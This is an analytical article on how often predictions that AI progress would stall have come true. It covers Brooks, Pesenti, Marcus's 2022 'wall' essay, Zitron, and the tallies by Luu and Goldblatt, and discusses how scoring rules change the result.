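More than eight years have passed without the winter he predicted. Taken literally, "at some point" can never be proved wrong, but a reader in 2018 who relied on "sooner rather than later" to decide where to work or invest would have missed most of the boom.

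### Brooks on the end of an era, 2018 to 2021

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. One prediction was that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over.

This prediction is about what journalists would write, so it could come true while deep learning flourished. In January 2020 Brooks thought it had not quite come true. A year later he decided that it had, citing an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That judgment is generous, because an article about a technique's limits does not announce the end of its era, and Brooks himself wrote in the same post that hype was still the main theme of press coverage.

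In the same post, Brooks made a claim about AI itself that he did not put in the table. He compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a successor to GPT-3, in November 2022.

Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) counts this as correct because large language models won general acceptance as the next big thing in 2023. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. But language models are deep learning. If they don't count as something beyond it, the prediction is still open until the end of 2027. Counting them would place most of the progress since 2020 after the deep learning era, and nobody else in the field describes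 it that way. By the middle of 2026, when he published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks had closed every item dated before 2030.

### Pesenti and the cost of experiments, 2019

In July 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told an audience that computing power still brought gains but that progress "will go slower", because nobody could keep multiplying the computing power by ten every year (VentureBeat, 2019). That December he told Will Knight (2019) of Wired that the cost of a top experiment was rising tenfold a year and might already be in seven figures, but that "it's not going to go to nine or ten figures", because nobody could afford it. He concluded that at some point "we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had.

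He was right that the growth rate would not last. If costs had kept growing tenfold a year, an experiment that cost $1 million in 2019 would cost $10 trillion in 2026, far more than any company spends.

Pesenti was wrong about the ceiling on costs. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop, an eleven-figure sum. A family of models is more than one experiment, but even a tenth of that sum would be ten figures. Growth from between $1 million and $10 million in 2019 to $10 billion is roughly threefold a year. Costs grew much more slowly than Pesenti's trend but still passed the limit he thought nobody could afford. He underestimated how much companies would pay once the products sold.

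Pesenti also told Knight that the field was "still progressing pretty fast", but later coverage left this out. Mic's headline, *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, presented his warning about future costs as a slowdown already under way. Mind Matters (2019) went further, claiming that researchers had "admitted that the end is near" on the basis of remarks made at a large AI conference that month. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had said that deep learning had quickly solved several old problems but did not seem well suited to many of those that remained. Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's pioneers, had said that machines learned in a very narrow way. Neither man had said that the end was near. Counting headlines therefore gives more failed stall predictions for December 2019 than counting what the researchers said.

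### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", 2022

Marcus published the most famous stall prediction of the deep-learning era, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. It challenged the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier. The researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall in a regular way as model size, training data and computing power increase. Many people concluded that larger models would keep getting more intelligent.

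Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so the measured improvement might not be in understanding. He also argued that the scaling laws were only observed regularities, which might stop holding, as the long trend of improvement in computer chips arguably had. He wrote, "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning ..." He cited recent work on models larger than GPT-3, in which increasing size had started to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

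A month later OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mocked the essay. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The essay's title became a running joke in the industry, and that joke has probably done more than any tally to spread the belief that stall predictions always fail.

### Alexander's five probabilities

Three months after the essay, Marcus and Scott Alexander argued about the same question on their blogs. Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 could correctly answer many of the questions Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 gave more right answers but saw no sign that it had a model of the world. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and his colleague Ernest Davis could find plenty of failures in its reasoning about time, causes and physical objects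 within a day.

Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 and still make silly mistakes, though people remember the two men as opposites.

Alexander and Marcus disagreed about what the mistakes meant. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander put the human brain at a hundred trillion, a figure he called irresponsible, which would make it 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. He did not see how Marcus could conclude from this that no system of this kind would ever match a brain. He also put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right against GPT-3's 63 percent, and asked whether the child lacked a model of the world too. He suggested that a model of the world might grow out of enough pattern-matching, and was "close to 50-50" on that.

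He ended with five forecasts, two of which have deadlines. The other three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, and can be settled only when people agree that it exists.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, and Marcus admits it | 97% | Came true |
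| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open, probably true |
| The first AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, without a shift to the hybrid systems that Marcus recommends | 66% | Open |
| The same, with no further change of paradigm beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Open |

The first forecast came true by Marcus's own account. He wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* in early 2025 that "we got one more huge advance since the 2022 paper", and he described GPT-4 as an across-the-board improvement on GPT-3. Alexander had given the forecast a 97 percent chance, and its success is little evidence of his skill, since almost any optimist would have got it right. It is more informative about the essay, because anyone who took the essay's title at face value in 2022 should have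 put the chance far lower.

The second forecast has three years left and no agreed judge. Alexander's example was a model that beats a ten-year-old on questions of this sort, which current models would very likely do. "Few or no embarrassing errors" is a harder standard, and Marcus was still listing errors such as invented figures and muddled dates in early 2025. The last two forecasts depend on what counts as a hybrid or a new paradigm. Alexander allowed for additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text, but he did not mention the new training methods that arrived two years later.

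### Smaller gains from larger models, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 Marcus asked whether generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, might turn out to be a financial dud. In March 2024 he reviewed his 2022 essay almost line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", but marked most of his statements as still true and thought a plateau might be coming. He noted that Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all recognised that possibility.

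The sceptics had their best moment that November, when several news organisations reported that the leading laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from larger training runs. The reports concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Microsoft was helping to pay for the larger runs, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceded the same month that pretraining alone was bringing smaller gains than it used to, as Marcus later recalled in Communications of the ACM.

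This claim holds up fairly well for pretraining, but it was already out of date for AI as a whole when it appeared. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The company rewarded the model when its reasoning led to a correct answer, and then let it use more computing power on each question. Nadella pointed to this approach in the same remarks and suggested that it might follow its own scaling laws. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 within months. Marcus objected that the new models had improved mainly at mathematics and programming, which was a fair description in early 2025.

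GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and disappointed many people. In his forecasts for the following year, Marcus called it "underwhelming", noted that it still made things up, and wrote that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. In October a Fortune writer wrote that "the temperature is dropping", although the research firm Gartner forecast nearly $1.5 trillion in global AI spending that year.

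GPT-5 disappointed people partly because of its timing. OpenAI had released its o3 model only four months earlier, so the step looked small even though the distance from GPT-4 was large. Capability kept rising by the usual measures. In May 2026 Marcus (2026), AI's best-known critic, called Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs software, the "biggest advance since GPT-4". His praise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, in August 2025, that AI was levelling off.

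### Predictions made in 2026

Most of the stall predictions of 2026 are about money, such as warnings of a bubble from central banks and fund managers. Marcus had forecast that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence. He added that valuations might rise before they fell, so a good year for AI shares could not prove him wrong.

On 13 November 2026 he wrote that things were "starting to fall apart". He argued that no company could keep a lead because all were using similar techniques and similar data. Prices had fallen and profits were still hard to make. He allowed that the models might be improving, but thought they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This prediction is very different from that of a wall in 2022, since models can keep improving while the firms that build them lose money. It would still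 count as correct if funding collapsed, but he set no date. The $10 billion he cites for a single family of models suggests that investors were still willing to fund AI.

People also still make the technical version of the prediction. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest findings of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. The study group thinks that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Marcus had written almost the same about scaling four and a half years earlier. AI advanced enormously in between, though that doesn't show that the Stanford group is wrong.

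Brooks's predictions are easier to score because they have a deadline. In January 2026 he listed five that run to 1 January 2036. One is that the hands of robots on the market will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond that date. Scoring it will still require a judgment about what counts as pathetic. The prediction covers only robotics, and it is closer to a claim that good robot hands are far off than to a claim that progress will stop. He also makes two predictions about language models, neither of them about a stall. He expects that the ability to explain which data led to which outputs will be key to using the models sensibly and safely, and that engineers will surround them with other machinery to keep them under control.

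### Marcus's defence of the 2022 essay

Marcus does not accept that he was wrong. On 9 May, Marcus (2026) complained that many people misremember the essay or never read it. He had argued that nobody would reach AGI by purely scaling language models, which means adding data and computing power to the existing design and changing nothing else. He had also argued that researchers would need symbolic tools, which are ordinary programs that follow explicit rules. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI. He wrote that the essay was not about revenue or the upper limits of AI.

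On this account, the later gains support Marcus because they came from reasoning training and tools, which the companies turned to after larger models had begun to disappoint. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check some of its model's answers during training. Claude Code combines a language model with 53 symbolic tools and, by his figure, 500,000 lines of conventional code. He had made a similar case about two earlier models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. When someone asked why he regarded such tools as a failure by the laboratories, Marcus (2026) replied that he instead saw them as "absolute vindication".

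Much of the essay fits this reading. In Fortune (2025), he identified the passage on scaling, which begins "There are serious holes in the scaling argument", as central to the essay. The essay also cited a Google paper which found that making models like GPT-3 larger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. About a third of the text is a history of the dispute between supporters of neural networks and supporters of symbolic AI, leading to the conclusion that a hybrid "seems the best way forward". Near the end he wrote that for the first time in 40 years he felt some optimism about AI, which he would be unlikely to write if he expected the whole field to stall.

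Other parts of the article do not fit that reading. The title is in the present tense and mentions deep learning but not scaling. The question below it, about what it would take for AI "to make real progress", implies that AI was not making any. Editors often write such lines, but Marcus has stood by the title, and in 2024 he wanted to soften it only slightly. In the article, he also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that deep learning would be able to do everything, and answered, "I seriously doubt it." That doubt applies to all deep learning, however it is trained.

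The defence also depends on a narrow meaning of "deep learning". Reasoning training adjusts the same kind of network by the same basic method, and DeepSeek's rules only marked the answers, so the network still had to learn how to find them. Claude Code is a better example for Marcus, because the tools do part of the work when the system runs. But by his definition hybrids were not new in 2022. In the essay he classed as hybrids both AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most people regard both as triumphs of deep learning. If every success that uses a conventional program somewhere is a success for hybrids, then "deep learning is hitting a wall" was a claim about a kind of system that the leading laboratories were already moving beyond, and readers could learn very little from it about what AI would do next.

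The remaining claim, that pure scaling would not be enough to reach AGI, is reasonable. It has not been disproved so far, and it deserves more credit than people who joke about it give it. But it is about the limits of one method and would have been just as true if AI had improved twice as fast, so it cannot also count as a successful forecast of a slowdown. Marcus sometimes wants it to count as one. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM remarked that several people now saw diminishing returns in language models, he replied that he had coined the phrase in the 2022 essay. Chollet had used it about deep learning in 2017, in the remark that Marcus quoted at the head of his own paper.

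Marcus's sentence about timing is the hardest to defend, even if it is read as a claim only about scaling. It places the limits of scaling in early 2022, a year before GPT-4, which he treats as the last great product of scaling. In 2025 he conceded that he had written the essay "too soon", by which he meant that the world had not been ready for it.

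## The view that the rate depends on who counts, and the tallies so far

Marcus and his critics disagree about whether one essay was right, and they disagree even more about his overall record. He gave himself seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions, while a critic gave the same predictions three and a quarter. Since two people can differ that much over seven predictions, any success rate quoted for AI sceptics may mostly reflect who did the scoring.

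The published tallies support this view for the sceptics' overall records, but much less for their stall predictions. Each tally also includes claims about company profits, chatbot errors and other matters, and the mix strongly affects the total. Claims that AI has stopped improving, or that the money is about to run out, score poorly in every outside count, and even Marcus admits that he misjudged the investors.

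### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a technology podcast and writes a newsletter that reportedly has 80,000 subscribers. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, he first argued in March 2024 that AI is a bubble, quoting analysts who thought it was at the peak of its hype.

In 2024 Zitron also predicted that the technology had little room left to improve. A user of the technology forum Hacker News, simianwords, collected several examples. Zitron wrote that he saw no signs that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could do significantly more than it already did. He believed "we're reaching the upper limits about what generative AI can do" and any further improvement would be linear. He also said that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video.

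One of Zitron's reasons was a shortage of data. In *Bubble Trouble*, he discussed a Wall Street Journal report that some people expected good training text to run out within two years. His other reason was hallucinations, the false statements that models present as true. Luu notes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron thought models had already improved on these as much as they would, which would have capped their performance at the 2024 level.

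Neither argument held up, and Luu thinks it was clear at the time that both were weak. A program can run the code that a model writes, report the errors and make the model try again until the tests pass, so the model doesn't have to be right the first time. Companies can also create practice problems for their models, which reduces the need for new text from the internet.

Zitron's remarks about the limits of transformers count as stall predictions by almost any standard because they concern the leading approach and the near future. They were wrong, as OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September of the same year and models have improved greatly since.

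Some readers still score Zitron's predictions as right. When simianwords posted the list, one person replied that scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do improve linearly, as Zitron had said they would. simianwords pointed to the research group METR, which had found exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The person then conceded that "some weird benchmarks" might show this. Linear improvement would not make Zitron right, because he had also said that the technology was close to its upper limit.

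Another reader defended the remark about video by arguing that Zitron uses "fixed" to mean turned into a business that justifies the spending. On this reading the prediction had come true, because OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was no longer available. simianwords roughly agreed about what had happened but had scored the prediction as a failure because the videos looked much better.

Zitron's predictions about the AI bubble are less specific. In *AI Bubble 2027*, an essay he published after Meta froze its AI hiring, he wrote that people asked him several times a day when the bubble would burst, and that he hesitated to give a direct timeline. In his first podcast monologue of 2026, he said he had "a strong gut instinct" that this would be the year of reckonings for the AI bubble (Zitron, 2026). That forecast has less than a month to run, and he did not say what would count as a reckoning.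 Asked on a radio programme how he could be so certain that a collapse was coming, he answered, "I feel it in my soul", according to a Wired profile excerpted by Longreads (2025).

He offers his own track record in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, where he rejects the charge of contrarianism and points out that he has attacked bubbles since 2021, including audio social networks and the digital collectibles known as NFTs. He also says he warned, "though not as clearly as I wished", that something was wrong at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX months before it failed. These calls deserve some credit, but they concern other industries, and he chose the examples himself. To judge how relevant they are to AI, we would also need to know about any bubble calls he got wrong.

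### Luu's count of Zitron's record

Dan Luu, a software engineer known for long, careful blog posts, checked Zitron's record in 2026 after seeing someone mock it on a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster. Luu suspected that the poster might have picked the worst examples.

When Luu reviewed famous futurists in 2022, he read whole books and generally stopped when an author began to repeat himself. Zitron repeats himself so often that Luu would have had to stop after a few predictions. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out some items where he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron, usually in a way that made Zitron look wrong.

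Luu also removed predictions that could not be disproved or were nearly certain to come true, and he scored only those whose outcome was already known. Zitron's prediction about OpenAI shows how much these choices matter. The Reddit poster had listed it as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so a literal scorer would count the prediction as correct. Luu gave him no credit, because OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, and a company in that position must either find money or fail.

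Leaving out the near-certainties is sensible, because including them can make a poor forecaster look accurate. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Suppose a pundit makes ten bold predictions with 99.9 percent confidence and all ten fail. The average score is 0.998. If the pundit adds 90 safe predictions with the same confidence and they all come true, the average improves to about 0.1 and the hit rate rises from zero to 90 percent.

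Luu concluded that Zitron's predictions had generally been wrong, as had his reasons. Zitron had called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year. Zitron had also implied that nobody would pay even $10 billion for the coding tool Cursor, which then sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026.

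These three predictions concern one chatbot's popularity, one company's sale price and another's financial health, so they are not stall predictions as this reference uses the term. Luu says he included the financial predictions for completeness and cares more about what AI can do. His verdict covers both kinds of prediction, so it is not a hit rate for stall predictions alone, though the predictions of a technical limit clearly failed too.

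Luu left out a third group of statements that would have made the record look worse. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he wrote that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Both claims are false, but Luu did not score them as predictions because they describe the past. A count of every claim that AI has stopped improving would include both.

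Luu's method has obvious weaknesses. Nobody knows which predictions ChatGPT missed, and it may have been more likely to find the ones that people had already discussed, which in Zitron's case are often the ones they had ridiculed. Luu was the only scorer, and he plainly could not stand the material; he stopped watching one talk after 90 seconds. He writes that going through a lot of bad reasoning makes him careless, and that his post almost certainly contains several errors. A reader has already found one, a prediction that Luu took to be about GPT-5 but that was probably about GPT-4.5. He thinks that doing the job well would require a team of people who score each item independently.

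Still, he does not seem to grade everyone harshly. He does not work at an AI laboratory, and his investments would gain from an AI boom only as any index fund would. His 2022 review was just as hard on the optimists, and in another review he praised the programmer Steve Yegge's predictions. The errors would also have to be enormous to turn a record he calls wrong "on roughly everything" into a good one. He is therefore probably right that the record is poor, but a precise percentage from this method would not mean much.

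Zitron does not appear to have answered Luu. Luu quotes an earlier Reddit comment in which Zitron said that he had thought through every point he made, and that people who do not do thorough work find his thoroughness frustrating. That thoroughness is open to question, because the journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one.

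Zitron's supporters have a better argument, that he is early rather than wrong. This could turn out to be true of the bubble, but it can't be true of the claim that models had reached their limit in 2024, because later events can't undo the improvement since then. Luu reports that a fair number of the people who wrote to him to complain deny that models have improved since 2023 or 2024.

### Goldblatt's count of Marcus's record

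The largest tally covers Marcus. Dave Goldblatt posted it online in March 2026 as *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026). He extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022 and compared them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He found that Marcus was more often right than wrong on the claims that could be checked, especially the specific and technical ones.

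Anthropic's Claude scored all 2,218 claims, while ChatGPT sorted claims into 164 themes and checked the themes against the AI companies' documentation. Goldblatt then combined the results and disclosed that no human had verified the verdicts.

When Goldblatt presented the work on Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, several people objected that the method was circular. Marcus's most persistent complaint is that language models are unreliable, and if they are, nobody should trust a language model's finding that he is right. Goldblatt replied that he had no clean answer, except that the data were public and anyone could check a verdict that looked wrong. One critic asked why strangers should do the checking that Goldblatt had skipped.

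The results were also hard to check. Another commenter looked up a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and could cause deaths, which Claude had marked as supported, and found no evidence or reasoning attached. Goldblatt said that real evidence for the claim existed, including crash investigations, but conceded that the dataset showed none of it. He agreed that without a record of the evidence and reasoning, the work was "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

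The choice of model matters too. Goldblatt said that Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as claims about security weaknesses, but disagreed on borderline cases, so some of his totals would probably have been different if he had relied mainly on ChatGPT. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt was more open about this problem, giving three AI assistants the same instructions for grading a set of forecasts and publishing their assessments alongside the forecaster's own.

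Many of the 2,218 claims are about the present, so even perfect scoring would not make this a tally of predictions. The dataset has a field for the period in which a claim should come true, but it is empty in both records that the Tesla critic quoted. One record describes the limits of current driver assistance, and the other is the claim about Tesla's product names. A third commenter picked out some claims that had counted in Marcus's favour, such as the statement that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand, which is true but is not evidence that Marcus can predict the future.

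Goldblatt found that the evidence supported 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41 percent of 63 claims about an AI bubble.

The second figure is less damning and less informative than it looks. Forty-one percent of 63 is about 26 claims, which leaves 37 that the evidence did not contradict. Some of the 37 may be right, and others may be mixed or still open. Marcus's hit rate on the bubble could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 37 are open and only the 26 failures count, to 59 percent, if all 37 are right.

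These 63 claims are also less than 3 percent of the total, so Marcus's overall score would have changed by less than three points even if he had been wrong about all of them. Anyone who quotes "more right than wrong" as evidence that AI is about to stall is relying mostly on claims about other subjects.

A commenter made roughly this objection, writing that many of Marcus's statements are easy to get right and the one that matters is his claim that deep learning is hitting a wall. Goldblatt agreed and called the overall accuracy "a distraction". He said that the evidence goes against Marcus most strongly on the wall claims, and that Marcus made them more often as the contradictions accumulated.

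So Goldblatt's tally, which has the most favourable headline result for a sceptic, agrees with Luu's about stall predictions. This agreement is some evidence, because Goldblatt had no apparent wish to make Marcus look bad, but it is weak, because a language model produced the verdicts and there is no record of the reasons for them.

Another commenter suggested scoring chains of claims together, so that a true statement would count for less if Marcus had used it to support a false one. For example, "Language models make things up" would score lower whenever he followed it with "so the industry will collapse". This would bring the score closer to what readers want to know, but someone would have to decide which claims support which, and Marcus would surely dispute the result.

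The verdicts on the bubble predictions may also soon be out of date. In November 2026, Marcus reported in *Marcus on AI* that the markets had lost $2.5 trillion in a day and that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". One bad day does not show that it has, but anyone who rescored the predictions after a lasting crash would change some of the marks that Claude gave in March.

### Seven predictions for 2024, marked twice

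Marcus also grades his own predictions. On 10 March 2024 he posted seven predictions for the year. At the end of the year, he wrote in *Review of past predictions* that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model the company had announced in December but not yet released.

He later asked one of his critics to review the list. The critic wrote the opposite of each prediction, judged which version described 2024 better, and gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1.

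| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | The critic | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 1 | 0.35 | The critic counted more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 1 | 0 | GPT-5 did not appear, but reasoning models did |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | None |
| Very little "moat", or protection from competitors | 1 | 0.8 | The leading companies stayed in the lead |
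| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 | Whether trying AI out counts as adopting it |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 1 | 0.1 | Whether to include the chipmaker Nvidia |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 | |

Three of the seven predictions, those about a massive advance, adoption and profits, account for 2.9 points of the 3.75-point gap. The critic thought a case could be made for four out of seven, and that five would be a stretch. A stricter scorer who counted only full marks would give Marcus two out of seven.

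Marcus has the better case on profits. He was writing about companies that build AI models, most of which were losing money, and not about Nvidia, which sells them chips. But he did not specify this in his original list, and "modest profits" could easily mean profits across the industry. His prediction about adoption included the word "lasting", so one year is too soon to judge it. Companies were rushing to try AI, but Marcus replied that trying it is not the same as adopting it, and that many firms had not seen the returns they expected.

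The disagreement about a massive advance matters most here, because it is the only one of the seven that comes close to a stall prediction. Marcus was annoyed to get no credit for it. He said that practically everybody had expected GPT-5 soon, and that he had taken a risk by predicting otherwise. He had some basis for this, since in January 2024 traders on a prediction market put the chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025 at 76 percent.

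But Marcus's sentence was about a massive advance and mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets, as an example. The reasoning models of late 2024 were a large step in mathematics, science and programming, and they changed how every leading company trains its systems. If OpenAI had called one of them GPT-5, Marcus would have been wrong. A prediction whose outcome depends on a company's choice of product name is badly worded, and the critic was right to look at the technology instead. Half a point would also be defensible, since half of the prediction failed but the other half came true when that was unlikely.

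The hit rate for stall predictions on this list is either one out of one or zero out of one, depending on the scorer. The totals include six other predictions, which make them look more substantial than they are.

### What Marcus left out of his totals

Marcus reviewed other predictions in the same post besides these seven. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding and it then raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He had also predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, which he now called overstated but worth partial credit. Adding these two by his own grading, and counting partial credit as half, would change the tally from seven out of seven to seven and a half out of nine. Both are about enthusiasm and money, where most people would look for the start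 of an AI winter.

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. Partway through the year, before GPT-5 came out, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that all of them still seemed to be on track. He was replying to people like the economist Tyler Cowen, who he complained went around shouting that Marcus was "always wrong". Many of the 25 say that something will not happen by December, so those were bound to look on track in the spring.

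At the end of the year Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct, or 94 percent. Few people would dispute most of these marks. He had predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue throughout the year, that models would keep hallucinating, and that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. A reader remarked at the time that even 5 percent would be massive for a single year. Luu would probably have excluded several of these predictions as near-certainties. Others were bolder, such as the prediction that human-level AI would not arrive in 2025, when Elon Musk had said it might.

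None of the seventeen is a prediction that progress will slow or that funding will fall. The closest to that are in the lower confidence groups, which his 94 percent leaves out. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations of major AI companies started to fall. A year later he was still warning that valuations might rise before they fell, so this prediction seems to have been wrong. With low confidence, he wrote that there could still be no model at the level expected of GPT-5. Whether that was right depends on what people think of the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August.

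Marcus deserves some credit for sorting his predictions by confidence, since few pundits do it. He was also less confident about his stall predictions than about the rest, as a good forecaster would be. But people who hear "sixteen out of seventeen" from a man famous for saying AI has hit a wall will naturally assume that some of the sixteen predicted a stall.

### Self-scoring and partial credit

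Forecasters who grade themselves sometimes report modest scores. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field that ends with forecasts, has graded 69 of its own and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Another nine are still open. Its success rate is 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 57 percent if they count for half. Most of the forecasts are about advances, so these rates don't measure how often stalls happen, but they show that partial credit alone can change a success rate by nine percentage points.

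Outsiders have scored the same forecasts. One was that strong results from Apple's research would speed up AI that runs on people's own devices. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* marks it wrong because Apple's effort flopped, but notes that such AI was growing anyway. A more generous scorer could give the forecast half a point for that growth.

The State of AI Report publishes its predictions in advance and later gives a verdict on every one, which makes failures hard to forget. Brooks (2025) does the same in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, his seventh yearly update. He can still grade generously, as he did on the end of the deep learning era, but readers can see each prediction and grade it themselves. They can also do this with Marcus's lists for 2024 and 2025. Zitron's predictions are scattered through long essays and podcasts, so someone has to find them before anyone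 can score them.

### Tallies of the optimists

The success rate of people who predict rapid progress also depends on who counts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection with a verdict on each item, includes a forecast that a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 percent. A sceptic could compile a long list of such failures and conclude that optimists are always wrong, just as optimists use failed stall predictions to conclude that sceptics are always wrong.

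In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the dates were still in the future, so they could not calculate a useful hit rate and looked for patterns instead. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. These patterns are good grounds for distrusting such dates, but they aren't evidence about whether AI will stall.

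Luu (2022) scored futurists' predictions one at a time and, in Linch's (2022) summary, found their record quite bad overall. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the research group Arb had also reviewed past futurists' records, and thought better of them. Some readers thought it unfair that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade predictions that said only that something "may" happen. But such predictions can't be wrong, so they can't show that anyone was right, and a futurist who wants credit for caution can give a probability instead.

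Luu's review also contains the widest gap between two counts of the same predictions. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, say that 86 percent of his predictions came true. Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7 percent had. A gap of 79 points is too large to come from a few borderline cases, so the two sides must have used very different standards for deciding that a prediction came true. People still quote the 86 percent figure four years after Luu published his.

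## What counts as a stall prediction and what counts as a hit

Anyone calculating a hit rate for the sceptics first has to set *coding rules*, which determine which statements to count and how to score them. Luu had a few, such as leaving out near-certainties, while Goldblatt left many of these decisions to language models.

Anyone scoring these predictions has to set the rules first, because most of the outcomes are already known. Otherwise, they could let their opinion of Gary Marcus determine whether they pick a reasonable-sounding rule that makes his 2022 essay a miss or one that excludes it.

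### Which statements to admit

Some of the most famous stall predictions are worded as claims about the present. Marcus, for example, wrote in 2022 that deep learning *is* hitting a wall. Counting only statements about the future would exclude his claim, the best-known failed prediction of the deep-learning era, and raise the sceptics' hit rate. The rate would also rise if every complaint about the present counted, because Chollet's remark that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017 was largely right about image recognition.

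A sensible compromise is to count a statement about the present as a prediction if it makes sense only when progress stays slow afterwards. Marcus's title counts because the word "wall" implies something the field will not get past within a year. Chollet's remark does not count because he was talking about two particular years.

Some statements that look like forecasts are only questions. *Another AI Winter*, a 2019 blog post, reported that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted a 20 percent fall in the number of employees at DeepMind within a year. Hanson replied that conference organisers had asked each speaker for a topic on which the audience could make forecasts, and that he had offered this one without predicting anything himself. Someone else in the discussion still thought Hanson had implied a chance of at least 50 percent, but could not recall a clear statement of it. The post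 now carries a correction, but a count based on its original wording would include a prediction that Hanson says he never made.

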